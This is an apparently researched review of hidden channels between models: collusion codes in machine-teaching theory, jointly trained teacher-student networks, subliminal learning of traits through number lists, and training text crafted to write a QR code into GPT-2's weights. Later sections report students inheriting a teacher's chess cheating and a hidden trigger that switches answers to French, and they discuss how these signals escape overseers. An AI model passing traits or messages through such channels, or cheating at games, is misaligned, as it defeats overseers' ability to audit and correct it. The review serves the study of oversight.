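Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether NLA descriptions help an outside reader. They asked the original Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text itself. The descriptions must therefore contain useful information that a reader can understand without having trained with the pair. However, both networks started from the original Qwen3-8B, so the reader was closely related to them. The test also doesn't measure the steganographic gap, because it leaves out the trained reconstructor.

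Bazzani and Mossing tracked several scores over 500 rounds of joint training, all of which improved during the first 100. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a book or the method behind the answer to a mathematics problem, while the reconstruction reward kept rising. The researchers suggest that details useful to an auditor may be replaced by details that help the reconstructor more. This could happen without the networks developing a code, but an overseer who watched only the reward would miss it.

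Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding truth directly. For the last 50 rounds of training, another language model checked the descriptions, rewarding claims it could verify and penalising those it could show to be false. They found that this made checkable claims substantially more accurate. The main drawback was that the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts the researchers had artificially added to the activations. When they used the same reward throughout training, the text became vague and full of hedges, so they limited the reward to a short final phase. The checking model can compare claims about the passage with the passage itself, but it has no similar record for claims about what the model being described was thinking, which are often the ones an auditor most wants to verify.

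## A teacher and a student that agree on a code

A set of training examples is also a message from whoever picks the examples to whoever learns from them. Researchers who study mathematical models of teaching were already worried in the early 1990s about private codes in such messages, which they call coding tricks or collusion. They have found it surprisingly hard to forbid these codes without also forbidding helpful teaching.

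### Naming a concept instead of teaching it

In this theory, a concept is a set of things, such as all red shapes, and a concept class is the list of concepts the learner considers possible. A labelled example is one thing together with a yes or no, depending on whether it belongs to the concept. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that fits one concept in the class and no other. The teaching dimension is the number of examples that the hardest concept needs:

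TD = maximum, over all concepts c in the class, of the size of the smallest teaching set for c

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) uses a class of four concepts that works like a seating puzzle. Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee sit around a table in that order, so Dee is also next to Ann. Two neighbours have won a prize, and the learner has to work out which two. Any single example leaves two possibilities. For instance, "Ann: yes" leaves Ann and Ben or Dee and Ann. Adding "Ben: yes" leaves only Ann and Ben, so the teaching dimension is 2.

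A teacher and learner who plan ahead need only one example. Suppose they number the people from Ann (1) to Dee (4) and write down the pairs in this order:

1. Ann and Ben
2. Ben and Cal
3. Dee and Ann
4. Cal and Dee

To teach a pair, the teacher gives the true label of the person with the same number. For Dee and Ann, that is "Cal: no". This label would also be true if Ann and Ben had won, but the teacher signals that pair with "Ann: yes". The two examples are equivalent as evidence, because each rules out the other two pairs. The learner can tell which pair the teacher means only from the numbering.

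The trick works for any concept class with at least as many possible examples as concepts. Numerical examples can carry even more information. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) considers a learner that has to find the boundary between two categories on a scale. If the learner assumes that a teacher chose the example, one example on the boundary is enough. The paper notes that in the extreme case, the examples no longer work as training data and only carry a coded message.

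### More evidence must not change the answer

The best-known rule against such tricks comes from Goldman and Mathias (1993), in *Teaching a Smarter Learner*, a report that became a journal article in 1996. The rule has two parts. The teacher's examples must be true of the concept, and the learner must still give the same answer if someone adds more true examples. If T(c) is the teacher's set for concept c and L(S) is the learner's answer to a set S, the second part is

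L(S) = c whenever S contains T(c) and every example in S is true of c

Zilles, Lange and colleagues explain in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011) that the rule is meant to stop a teacher from sending information by leaving examples out. They imagine an adversary who can add true examples to the teacher's set before it reaches the learner.

The numbering trick breaks this rule. Suppose the learner receives both "Ann: yes" and "Cal: no". If the teacher sent the first and the adversary added the second, the learner has to answer "Ann and Ben". If the adversary added the first and the teacher sent the second, the learner has to answer "Dee and Ann". But the learner sees the same set in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

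Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that a teacher who gives true examples can violate the rule only through a conflict of this kind. Two concepts clash if the teaching examples for each are also true of the other. If any two concepts clash, no learner can satisfy the rule, for the reason just given. If none do, a learner can satisfy it by looking for a concept that fits everything in S and whose own teaching examples are all in S. Two concepts can't both qualify, because they would clash.

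Kirkpatrick and colleagues call this no-clash teaching. Since it assumes nothing beyond Goldman and Mathias's rule, no method that obeys the rule can need fewer examples for a class's hardest concept. But finding the best such teacher can take a lot of computation. It is NP-hard even to decide whether one "yes" example per concept is enough, so no known method stays fast as the class grows.

### How much code the rule permits

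The best teacher under Goldman and Mathias's rule still needs only one example for the seating puzzle. The teacher names the first winner in seating order, so "Ann: yes" means Ann and Ben, "Ben: yes" means Ben and Cal, and so on. Extra true examples never change the learner's answer. However, "Ann: yes" gives no evidence of whether the other winner is Ben or Dee. The learner knows it is Ben only because the teacher and learner have agreed that the teacher will name the first winner.

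In *On Batch Teaching Without Collusion*, Fallat, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2022) point out that naming the second winner works just as well and uses the same four examples. If the teacher follows one convention and the learner the other, the learner gets every pair wrong. The relabelling argument therefore still applies to a teacher and learner that most of the field would accept as free of collusion.

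The hidden part can be as large as the visible part. Suppose a concept is any combination of answers to ten unrelated yes-or-no questions. A teacher without a code has to give all ten answers, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues prove that five are enough under Goldman and Mathias's rule. The teacher groups the questions in pairs and answers one question from each. For questions a and b, it can use this code:

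| True answers | Teacher shows |
|---|---|
| a no, b no | a: no |
| a yes, b no | b: no |
| a no, b yes | b: yes |
| a yes, b yes | a: yes |

A learner that sees "b: no" concludes that the answer to a is yes, although b has nothing to do with a. The teacher conveys the second answer through its choice of question, as it conveyed the verdict on a beer through the choice between a comma and a full stop. The rule allows this because any true example added later only confirms what the learner has already concluded. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also prove that at least five examples are needed, so for these questions the rule allows at most one hidden answer for each visible one.

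If the labels only have to be true, three examples are enough to convey any of the 1,024 combinations of answers. There are 1,161 sets of at most three labelled examples, and the teacher and student can assign each combination its own set of true examples. Two examples are not enough, because there are only 201 sets of at most two.

Fallat and colleagues propose a stricter rule. A teacher passes only if no other teacher could use the same sets of examples with different meanings. A newcomer who knows which sets are in use can then work out what each one stands for. The rule excludes both one-example conventions for the seating puzzle.

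Fallat and colleagues show that the teachers that need the fewest examples under the stricter rule use preference-based teaching. In this method, the teacher and learner share a ranking of the concepts, and the learner picks the highest-ranked concept that fits the examples. The table shows the minimum number of examples needed to teach the hardest concept under each rule.

| Rule | Seating puzzle | Ten questions |
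|---|---|---|
| The examples fit only one concept | 2 | 10 |
| No other teacher could use the same sets differently | 2 | 10 |
| Extra true examples don't change the answer | 1 | 5 |
| The labels are true | 1 | 3 |

In these two cases, the stricter rule removes the whole saving. Fallat and colleagues cite a proof that the difference between the two middle rules can grow without limit in other classes.

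### Where helpful teaching ends and coding begins

Requiring examples that fit only one concept would forbid codes, but it would also forbid ordinary inferences from the fact that a teacher is trying to help. Zilles and colleagues describe a class in which either exactly one of n things belongs to the concept or none does. To prove that none does, the teacher has to go through all n. But a learner that trusts the teacher can conclude this from a single "no", because a helpful teacher would have shown the thing that belongs if there were one.

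They also ask the reader to guess a rule from two strings that satisfy it, 0100 and 0111. Most people would say that the string must start with 01, because a helpful teacher wouldn't have kept the first two digits the same for no reason. For rules of this kind on four digits, this inference cuts the number of examples needed from 16 to two. Zilles and colleagues argue that this is not a coding trick, because the teacher and learner can work out the strategy separately, without agreeing on an order for the concepts or examples.

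That is a useful distinction, but *Preference-based Teaching* (2017) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a coding trick, partly because a learner always decodes examples into a concept. Among the proposals Milli and colleagues review, one requires the method to work for any ordering of the concepts or examples, and another gives the teacher and student incompatible sets of hypotheses. When examples arrive one at a time, their order can also hide a code. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020) extends Goldman and Mathias's rule to this case, which it describes as poorly understood.

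The debate continues. Simon and Telle (2026), in *Matching-based Parameters in Machine Teaching*, report that many models still follow Goldman and Mathias, while some recent papers consider the rule unnatural for certain applications. One alternative has three conditions:

- Adding concepts to the class never reduces the number of examples needed.
- Adding things to choose examples from never increases it.
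- No concept's set of examples contains another's.

A code can easily satisfy the last condition. The numbering trick for the seating puzzle does so because every pair has its own single example. Simon and Telle prove that when teaching uses the fewest examples that the last condition allows, that number also satisfies the other two conditions. These conditions therefore can't replace a rule against private conventions.

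Another approach is to limit what the teacher can do. In *Teaching with IMPACT* (Trimbach and Littman, 2019), the teacher receives randomly drawn examples with true labels and can only withhold some of them. It can't invent, relabel or reorder examples, or exchange messages with the learner. These limits rule out several ways of sending a code, but the teacher still chooses what to leave out, and in the ten-question example that choice conveyed half the answers.

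Trimbach and Littman's method also depends on the teacher's freedom to choose examples. The teacher shows a different selection in each round, which lets a simple learner learn complex concepts step by step. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program could learn some of these concepts from random examples alone. A ban on informative selection would therefore remove the benefit of having a teacher.

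### Training the teacher against a frozen student

Joint training can give a neural network teacher and student a shared numbering that nobody wrote down in advance, as it does with agents that invent their own signals. Milli and colleagues therefore compared ways of training the pair and looked at the examples the teacher chose.

Their teacher T receives a concept c and the student's latest guess, and outputs an example. The student S remembers the examples so far and guesses again:

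e_k = T(c, ĉ_{k−1}), then ĉ_k = S(e_1, …, e_k)

where e_k is the kth example and ĉ_k is the guess that follows it. The loss measures how far the student's final guess is from c, although in some tasks Milli and colleagues added up the losses for all the guesses. Nothing in this loss requires the examples to be true of the concept, so the teacher has more freedom than any of the teachers in the theory above.

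When the teacher has to choose an image from a list, a method called Gumbel-Softmax replaces the discrete choice with a smooth approximation so that the gradient can pass from the student back to the teacher.

The alternative, which Milli and colleagues call best response, has two stages:

1. Train the student alone on random true examples of each concept.
2. Freeze the student's weights and train the teacher to pick examples that lower the loss.

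The frozen student keeps new examples in its memory, so its guess still changes as they arrive, but it can't change how it interprets them.

Milli and colleagues took the idea from a model of how people teach, developed by the psychologist Patrick Shafto and colleagues:

P_teacher(e | c) ∝ P_student(c | e)^α

P_student(c | e) ∝ P_teacher(e | c) · P(c)

The teacher is more likely to choose examples that lead the student to assign a high probability to the right concept, and a larger α strengthens this tendency. The student accounts for how the teacher would choose. Many teacher-student pairs satisfy both equations, including pairs with a private code, so the result depends on where the iteration starts. Shafto and colleagues suggest starting with a teacher that picks true examples at random, and found that this leads to strategies like those of human teachers. Training the student on random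 examples and then fitting the teacher to it amounts to one round of these equations.

The seating puzzle shows why the starting point matters. A teacher that picks true examples at random gives "Ann: yes" equally often whether the pair is Ann and Ben or Dee and Ann, so the student assigns each pair a probability of one half. The same is true of every other example, so no example works better than another, and applying the equations again changes nothing. A convention such as "name the first winner" needs an initial bias towards one meaning, which the random starting weights can provide in joint training.

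### Rectangles, lines, shapes and animals

Milli and colleagues compared the two methods on four kinds of concept. The teacher had to convey each concept in two examples. In the best-response method, the student had first learned from random examples, ten at a time for rectangles and five at a time for the other three kinds.

In the first task, the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points. People acting as teachers in this game tend to show two opposite corners, and the teacher with the frozen student learned to do nearly the same. It kept its points inside the rectangle only because its student had learned that examples lie there. The jointly trained student also identified the rectangle from two points, but the researchers could see no clear connection between the points and the rectangle. The relabelling argument explains why this is possible. A rectangle is defined by four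 numbers, and so are two points, so any reversible mapping between them can give a perfect score.

In the second task, the examples were lines whose lengths clustered around two typical values, and the student had to identify both values. Two random examples would come from the same cluster half the time, but with the frozen student, the teacher usually showed one line from each. Milli and colleagues could not interpret the jointly trained teacher's choices.

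The third task used pictures of shapes that varied in size, colour, outline and whether they had a border. Each concept specified one to three of these properties. The intuitive strategy is to show two pictures that share only the required properties. To teach "red", the teacher with the frozen student showed a large red square without a border and a small red circle with one. People reason the same way when they infer "starts with 01" from 0100 and 0111.

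With the frozen student, the teacher followed the intuitive strategy in 87% of cases. Random examples matched it 36% of the time, and the jointly trained teacher's examples never did. Random examples matched more often because they always belonged to the concept, while the jointly trained teacher could choose any picture. The 36 kinds of picture make 1,296 ordered pairs, far more than the 107 possible concepts. A code that assigned one of these pairs to each concept arbitrarily would match the intuitive strategy about 1% of the time, which is close to the jointly trained teacher's 0%.

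The last task used animal photographs from ImageNet, a large collection organized into a hierarchy of categories. A concept could be a single species or a broader group. The intuitive way to teach a group is to show two species that share no narrower group. An orangutan and a siamang together suggest "ape", while two siamangs would suggest something more specific. Milli and colleagues tested this on the ape, parrot and feline branches, which had 16, 19 and 57 concepts. For the broader groups, the teacher with the frozen student used the intuitive strategy every time. The jointly trained teacher used it at most 20% of the time on any branch, less often than random examples matched it.

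For rectangles, shapes and animals, the intuitive strategy suits a student that guesses the smallest concept containing all the examples. Such a student also satisfies Goldman and Mathias's rule, because adding another point inside the rectangle, another red shape or another ape would not change its guess. Milli and colleagues did not test whether their trained students behaved this way.

Taking more turns, with each network training while the other was frozen, did not make the examples more interpretable than a single turn did. The student's initial training also did not help if both networks then trained together, a result that Milli and colleagues report in a footnote without figures.

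This seems to conflict with Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, whose text stayed readable after a supervised start followed by joint training. But their training also penalized moving away from the starting text, while nothing in Milli's joint training discouraged the student from abandoning what it had learned.

### Testing the examples on people

Milli and colleagues tested two of the tasks on workers recruited online, because a strategy that looks sensible to researchers may still teach people poorly. In the line task, 60 people tried to learn ten concepts. Half saw two random examples of each concept, and half saw two chosen by the teacher that had trained with the frozen student. All participants then rated how likely each of five new lines was to belong to the concept, and the researchers counted a concept as learned only if all five ratings were on the correct side.

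People taught by the network learned 18% of the concepts, compared with 8% for people given random examples. Tossing a coin for each line would give about 3%. Results varied widely among people taught by the network. The best learned 70%, while nobody given random examples learned more than 20%. Many people seem to have taken the two lines as the ends of a single range, whereas the frozen student had learned to expect two clusters.

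In the shapes task, 80 people saw two examples of each of ten concepts, then classified four new pictures per concept, two of which fit the concept. People shown examples chosen by the network were right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for people shown random examples and the 50% expected from guessing. Milli and colleagues think people paid too much attention to colour.

Both differences were statistically significant, so the network's examples helped people somewhat more than random ones. Neither test included the jointly trained teacher, so the results don't show how much of that advantage came from freezing the student. The jointly trained teacher's examples would probably have done worse, because they rarely matched the intuitive strategies.

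The mistakes people made also point to a limit of the method. Freezing the student forces the teacher to adapt to the student's expectations, which helps an overseer only if those expectations resemble a person's. Milli and colleagues leave open how to ensure that people have the right idea of which concepts are possible.

### What the toy tasks leave open

These experiments are good evidence that joint training can produce private codes made of examples. They are weaker evidence about whether a frozen student prevents hidden signals in general, because the tasks left little room for them. In the picture tasks, the teacher chose from existing images and couldn't alter them. In the other tasks, each example was one or two numbers. A teacher that generates whole images or documents would have room for the adversarial signals described earlier, which these tasks couldn't reveal.

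The measures of interpretability could also miss a code. Each species in the animal task had ten photographs, so there were 100 ways to show one orangutan and one siamang. All of them count as a perfect match with the intuitive strategy, so a teacher could use the choice among them to send information and still score 100%. Nothing suggests that this happened with the frozen student, which had no chance to learn such a code. But an overseer can't rely on this score alone to check a jointly trained pair.

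Milli and colleagues did not test the jointly trained teacher's examples on a fresh student, one that had never trained with that teacher. If the code is as arbitrary as it looks, a fresh student would very likely misread the examples, but the published results show only that they differ from what a person would choose.

These tasks differ most from ordinary machine learning in how the student learns. Milli's student learns a concept by holding two examples in memory, without changing its weights. In ordinary machine learning, a student trained on a teacher's material changes its weights, often over thousands of gradient steps, and the material can affect abilities and habits that don't appear in any of the examples.

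## Training data that teaches more than it appears to say

A student model that learns by changing its weights can acquire traits that its training data doesn't mention. In subliminal learning, a student language model acquires a teacher model's preference for an animal by training on lists of numbers that the teacher wrote. The two models don't train together, and the teacher gets no reward for what happens to the student. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026. *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, Hughes's news report on the study, describes violent tendencies passing between models through data with no reference to violence.

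### Number lists that pass on a preference

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated Cloud's experiment with open models. The procedure has four steps:

1. The teacher receives an instruction such as "You love cats", followed by requests to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
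3. The student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each, and count the answers that name the animal.

The teacher is also told to fill its answers with its love for the animal, though there is no obvious way to do that in a list of numbers. Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training and, with one successful choice of settings, in 50.4% after training on numbers from a teacher told to love wolves.

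Nief and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers traced the signal to the digits where a model with the preference and a model without it make different predictions. When the researchers excluded these digits from the student's training, the effect disappeared. A person reading the lists would have no reason to notice those digits.

### One small step towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about why this can happen when teacher and student start with the same weights. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give its core in a few symbols. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that learning a trait moves the teacher to θ₀ + Δ. Let J be a table showing how much each output that the student will copy changes when each weight changes slightly. If the teacher's move is small, those outputs change by about JΔ. A student that starts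 at θ₀ and takes one gradient step to match them moves in the direction

JᵀJΔ

To see how far this agrees with the teacher's own move, multiply the two:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

The result is a sum of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's move, regardless of the trait or the training material. If the teacher's move was a small gradient step that reduced some loss, such as the loss for failing to name owls, the student's step either reduces that loss too or leaves it unchanged.

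The effect occurs even in a network with only two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The network's preference for owls is a, and the number it outputs is a + b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises a to 1, so the number it outputs rises from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights is then trained to output 1. Gradient descent raises both of its weights to ½, because they affect the number equally. The student now has half the teacher's preference for owls, although its training involved only the number. In a student with different wiring, where the preference for owls is a − b, the same training would leave that preference at 0.

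The product is zero when the teacher's change does not affect the outputs that the student copies. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why even random noise works as training input. Noise activates every part of a network, so the trait nearly always has some effect on the outputs.

The theorem covers only the student's first step. Zhang and Chen point out that J changes as the student moves, so later steps could go in a different direction. They also found that transfer weakened when the teacher had moved very far from the shared starting point. The theorem also doesn't guarantee a large effect, since even a tiny positive number satisfies it.

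Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied the later training steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that were not used in the teacher's training. A student with the same starting weights learned to copy only the teacher's spare outputs on images of pure noise. Without training on a picture of a digit, it identified an average of 55% of real digits over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

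At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that would help the student copy the spare outputs with the direction that would help it recognise digits. The two agreed in 78% of steps, but their average similarity was only 0.0075, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When the researchers removed the part that agreed from every step, the student copied the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10%. This is good evidence that many small effects add up to a real skill. However, using this method as a remedy requires knowing which trait to remove. A milder method, which penalised the student for moving away from its starting behaviour early in training, reduced its accuracy only to 49%.

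Spare outputs and unlimited noise give a student an unusual amount of information about its teacher. Zhang and Chen also tested students that received less. They taught a classifier of digits and clothes to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a copy of the original classifier to match only the altered classifier's answers about digits. Convolutional students, the standard type for images, picked up essentially none of the confusion. A very narrow network of a simpler type picked up about 41% of it, and a simulated quantum network picked up 95%.

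### How much teacher and student have to share

Cloud and colleagues found that a model could pass on a preference for owls to a copy of itself, but GPT-4.1 could not pass it on to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests that a preference shifts the numbers the teacher generates in an essentially random way, so only a model with nearly the same internal structure can pick up the preference from them. The relabelling argument implies that separate pairs of networks will usually arrive at different codes, but two copies of one model already share a code without joint training, because they have the same weights.

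In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the two models have to share. They used small models whose developers had released versions with different starting weights and with the same training texts in a different order. They counted a run as successful if the student was more likely to name the animal than every control student. The control students had trained on numbers from a model without the preference. The first four rows are for Pythia-160M.

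| What teacher and student have in common | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training texts only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same family, different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

In every row of the table, successes were more common than chance would explain, so a shared start isn't strictly necessary. Without one, most runs failed and the typical gain was tiny, although one student with neither the same start nor the same order gained 61 points. The pattern was also less clear in the OLMo models, where pairs that shared only their starting weights succeeded less often (37%) than pairs that shared only their training texts (48%). Tang and colleagues tried many training settings to find out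 whether transfer was possible at all, so the table doesn't reliably show how often it happens in practice.

Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number comes first in a teacher's lists. Tang and colleagues made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists had no other pattern, yet they preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier studies of larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect. At least in the Pythia models, an overseer with a normal tally for comparison could detect much of the signal by counting first numbers, but could not tell from the count alone that the difference stood for an elephant.

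Developers often train a student on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than finished text. In one version that Tang and colleagues studied, the student writes all the text and the teacher supplies only the probabilities. The preference still transferred, and with less training than through number lists. Even if the text mentions no animals, a teacher that prefers bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability. When the researchers removed the names of ten animals from the comparison between the teacher's and student's probabilities, transfer fell sharply but not to zero.

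### When the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA, a cheap training method that freezes the original weights W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here α sets the size of the correction BA, and the rank r limits its complexity. The student named the wolf in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead.

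The opening text also had a large effect on how often a student named the wolf. The student that named it 50.4% of the time had trained with Qwen's standard opening, which says that the model is Qwen and a helpful assistant. When tested without that opening, it named the wolf only 12.9% of the time. Another student trained with an opening that called it ChatGPT. It named the wolf 97.9% of the time when the question followed that opening, but 0.9% when it followed the Qwen opening. An overseer who tested this student with the wrong opening would conclude that it had learned nothing about wolves.

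*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no effect in three models when it trained all the weights. It found none with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. However, Tang and colleagues produced transfer in Pythia-160M by training all the weights with SGD at a learning rate well above the usual value for other methods. LoRA is therefore not essential, though it may be why the effect appears at commonly used settings.

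If a student's behaviour doesn't change after training, that is weak evidence that its training data contain no hidden information. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a search method that approximately recovers the teacher's instruction from the data the teacher wrote. The method worked even on data that had hardly any effect on Llama 3 students, so the data contained information that ordinary training failed to turn into behaviour.

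Testing a student only by asking it questions can also miss some changes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained students on numbers and then examined how they represented images internally. In 53 of 56 students, the representations of unrelated images had moved closer to the teacher's trait, such as an animal or a colour, even when the teacher was told to hate that trait. Students named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time if their teacher loved it and 3% of the time if their teacher hated it, but the shift in their image representations was similar in both cases.

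### Skills, triggers and cheating

A one-sentence instruction can give a model a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits that require training can spread in the same way as that preference. They trained a Qwen model to count how often a letter appears in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. This teacher then answered ordinary requests, and a filter removed any exchange containing words related to counting letters or spelling.

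A student trained on 11,000 of these answers scored 44.1% at counting letters, though nobody reading the answers would have expected them to teach that skill. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests scored 26.6%, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers trained only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, in both teacher and student, the student reached 59.8%.

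A skill the student lacked entirely was harder to pass on. Dubiński and colleagues built a tiny random neural network that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher to predict its outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's word lists and everyday answers explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. The student reached 38% only when it trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position. A student trained on the text alone did no better than always guessing the average. Even so, all its answers consisted of four numbers, a format the original model had used in only 0.1% of cases.

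The other traits were closer to what safety researchers worry about. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained on number sequences without names or French, answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. Another teacher cheated at chess, for instance by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both experiments, the students received the teacher's probabilities as well as the number lists. Dubiński and colleagues also used the same base model for teacher and student, so their results don't show whether these traits would transfer to an unrelated model.

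### Rewarding each text for its effect on the learner

Subliminal learning is an accident, since nobody chooses the numbers for their effect on the student. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, do choose texts for their effect. Their method, dataset policy gradients, trains a generator to write texts that change a target model in a particular way. Each round has five steps:

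1. The generator, a Llama 3.2 model, paraphrases a batch of Wikipedia articles.
2. The target model starts with its original weights and trains on the paraphrases in the normal way.
3. A program calculates a score Φ for the trained target.
4. The program works out how much Φ would change if each text had counted slightly more in training. This is the text's reward.
5. The generator's weights change so that texts with higher rewards become more likely, and the program discards the trained target.

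For the fourth step, the program multiplies the target's loss on text i by a weight wᵢ. Every wᵢ is 1, so these weights have no effect on the training, but the program can still calculate the effect of a slight change in one of them:

rᵢ = ∂Φ / ∂wᵢ, with every wᵢ = 1

This is a metagradient, a gradient with respect to part of the training process instead of the model's weights. The program calculates it by working backwards from the score through every step of the target's training.

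The formula is simple if the target takes just one step of SGD with learning rate η:

rᵢ = −η · ∇Φ · ∇ℓ(xᵢ)

where ∇ℓ(xᵢ) is the gradient of the target's loss on text i and ∇Φ is the gradient of the score. Training moves the target against ∇ℓ(xᵢ), so the reward is positive when the text pushes the target towards a higher score. If Φ is the value of a single weight, a text that raises the weight by 0.002 earns 0.002, and a text that lowers it by 0.001 earns −0.001.

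The theorem about subliminal learning is also about whether two directions agree, which they do there because the teacher and student start from the same weights. Dataset policy gradients instead reward the generator for finding texts that make the directions agree, so the generator and the target can be entirely different models.

A more obvious method would give the generator a single reward for the whole batch. That reward would reflect tens of thousands of texts at once and say little about any one of them. Thrush and colleagues prove that their rewards for individual texts push the generator in nearly the same direction as the ideal but impractical calculation. The error is at most of order

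η^¼ · B^(−½) + √(ηT)

where B is the number of texts per training step and T is the number of steps. Large batches and a small learning rate therefore make the approximation better. But the proof assumes that the target trains with SGD and that its loss is convex, roughly a single smooth valley, which isn't true of language models. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

### A QR code in GPT-2's weights

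GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, ends with a table of weights that turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. Thrush and colleagues chose a 21-by-21 corner of this table and a QR code of the same size. Each square of the code specified whether the matching weight should rise or fall during training. The score Φ was higher when the weights moved in the specified directions.

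In each of 200 rounds, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps. By the end, plotting which weights had risen and which had fallen produced a QR code that a scanner could read. Because the experiment required so much computing, the researchers ran it only once and did not run separate checks on unseen articles along the way.

The hidden message was small compared with the text that carried it. A picture of 21 by 21 squares contains 441 yes-or-no choices, or one for every 223 paraphrases. Each paraphrase needed to have only a very slight effect, which helps explain how the text could stay ordinary.

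A smaller version allowed more careful tests. The pattern was the number 67, drawn on a 6 by 7 grid, and the researchers checked it with articles the generator had not trained on. The best generator set all 42 weights in the right direction, which would happen by chance about once in 4.4 trillion attempts. A first run came close, and a second with a different sample of articles succeeded. Generators whose rewards were based on only 1 or 8 steps of GPT-2's training never produced a perfect picture.

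Thrush and colleagues also tested whether the rewards could convey very specific information to the generator. They chose a random 32-character identifier and set Φ to rise as the target, now another Llama 3.2 model, became better at predicting it. The identifier was not in the generator's instructions or initial texts, but after enough rounds the generator wrote it out in full.

### Why the optimiser mattered

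The 67 and the identifier both depended on how the target updated its weights. They succeeded with Adam, a common alternative to SGD, but failed with SGD even though the researchers tried up to 14 learning rates. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to rescale each weight's step, so a weight with small gradients can move about as far as one with large gradients. A text's effect then depends on how it changes this rescaling as well as on its own gradient. The generator was therefore adapting to the details of how the target learned as well as to the target's weights.

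The contrast is less clear in a test with other languages. The score measured how well a Llama model predicted stories in Spanish, while the generator's instructions and source articles were in English. The generator switched to Spanish with Adam but did not reliably do so with SGD. Thrush and colleagues then trained the Llama model on 10 million tokens from each generator, using Adam both times, and measured its perplexity on new Spanish stories, where lower perplexity means better prediction.

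| Training material | Perplexity on Spanish stories |
|---|---|
| None | 204 |
| Texts from the untrained generator | 218 |
| Texts from the generator trained with SGD | 54 |
| Texts from the generator trained with Adam | 31 |

The SGD generator's texts cut perplexity by almost three-quarters, although Thrush and colleagues say the texts were not in the right language. The texts also cut the perplexity of a related model that the generator had never trained with, from 163 to 34. This looks like a strong example of data teaching more than they appear to say, but part of the cause may have been visible in the texts. The test consisted of stories, and the SGD generator may have started writing stories, as the Adam generator did before it switched to Spanish.

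### A target that starts afresh every round

The target returns to its original weights at the start of each round, so it can't develop a shared code with the generator, the way a jointly trained teacher and student can come to use a giraffe to mean "dog". Only the generator improves from one round to the next, by learning how one fixed learner reacts to different texts.

This kind of hidden channel doesn't require the generator to have trained with a particular copy of the target. Any copy of GPT-2 with the standard weights should react to the texts in the same way, and the result of 67 came from fresh copies. A model with different starting weights might react differently, but the experiments with patterns all used GPT-2.

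### Whether the texts stayed readable

The texts that put 67 into GPT-2 mostly still looked like paraphrases. In the published samples, the generator rewrote an article about Timo Gottschalk, a German rally co-driver. After the last round, it wrote a coherent short biography under a suitable heading, with a needless introduction promising to correct some errors. Earlier samples were odder. One had a scrap of code in the middle of a sentence, and in another the generator wrote that nobody had supplied an article. Thrush and colleagues conclude that the texts still appear normal, but they published samples for only one article and did not measure readability.

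Other goals produced text that an overseer would notice at once. When the score rewarded GPT-2 for having smaller weights throughout the output table, the generator was writing strings of unconnected words by round 48. When the goal was the identifier, the generator put it at the top of the page, followed by the solution to an unrelated algebra problem. The metagradient reward doesn't measure readability, so whether the text stays normal depends partly on the goal. A small pattern in a corner of the weights may require less distortion of the text than a change to the entire table.

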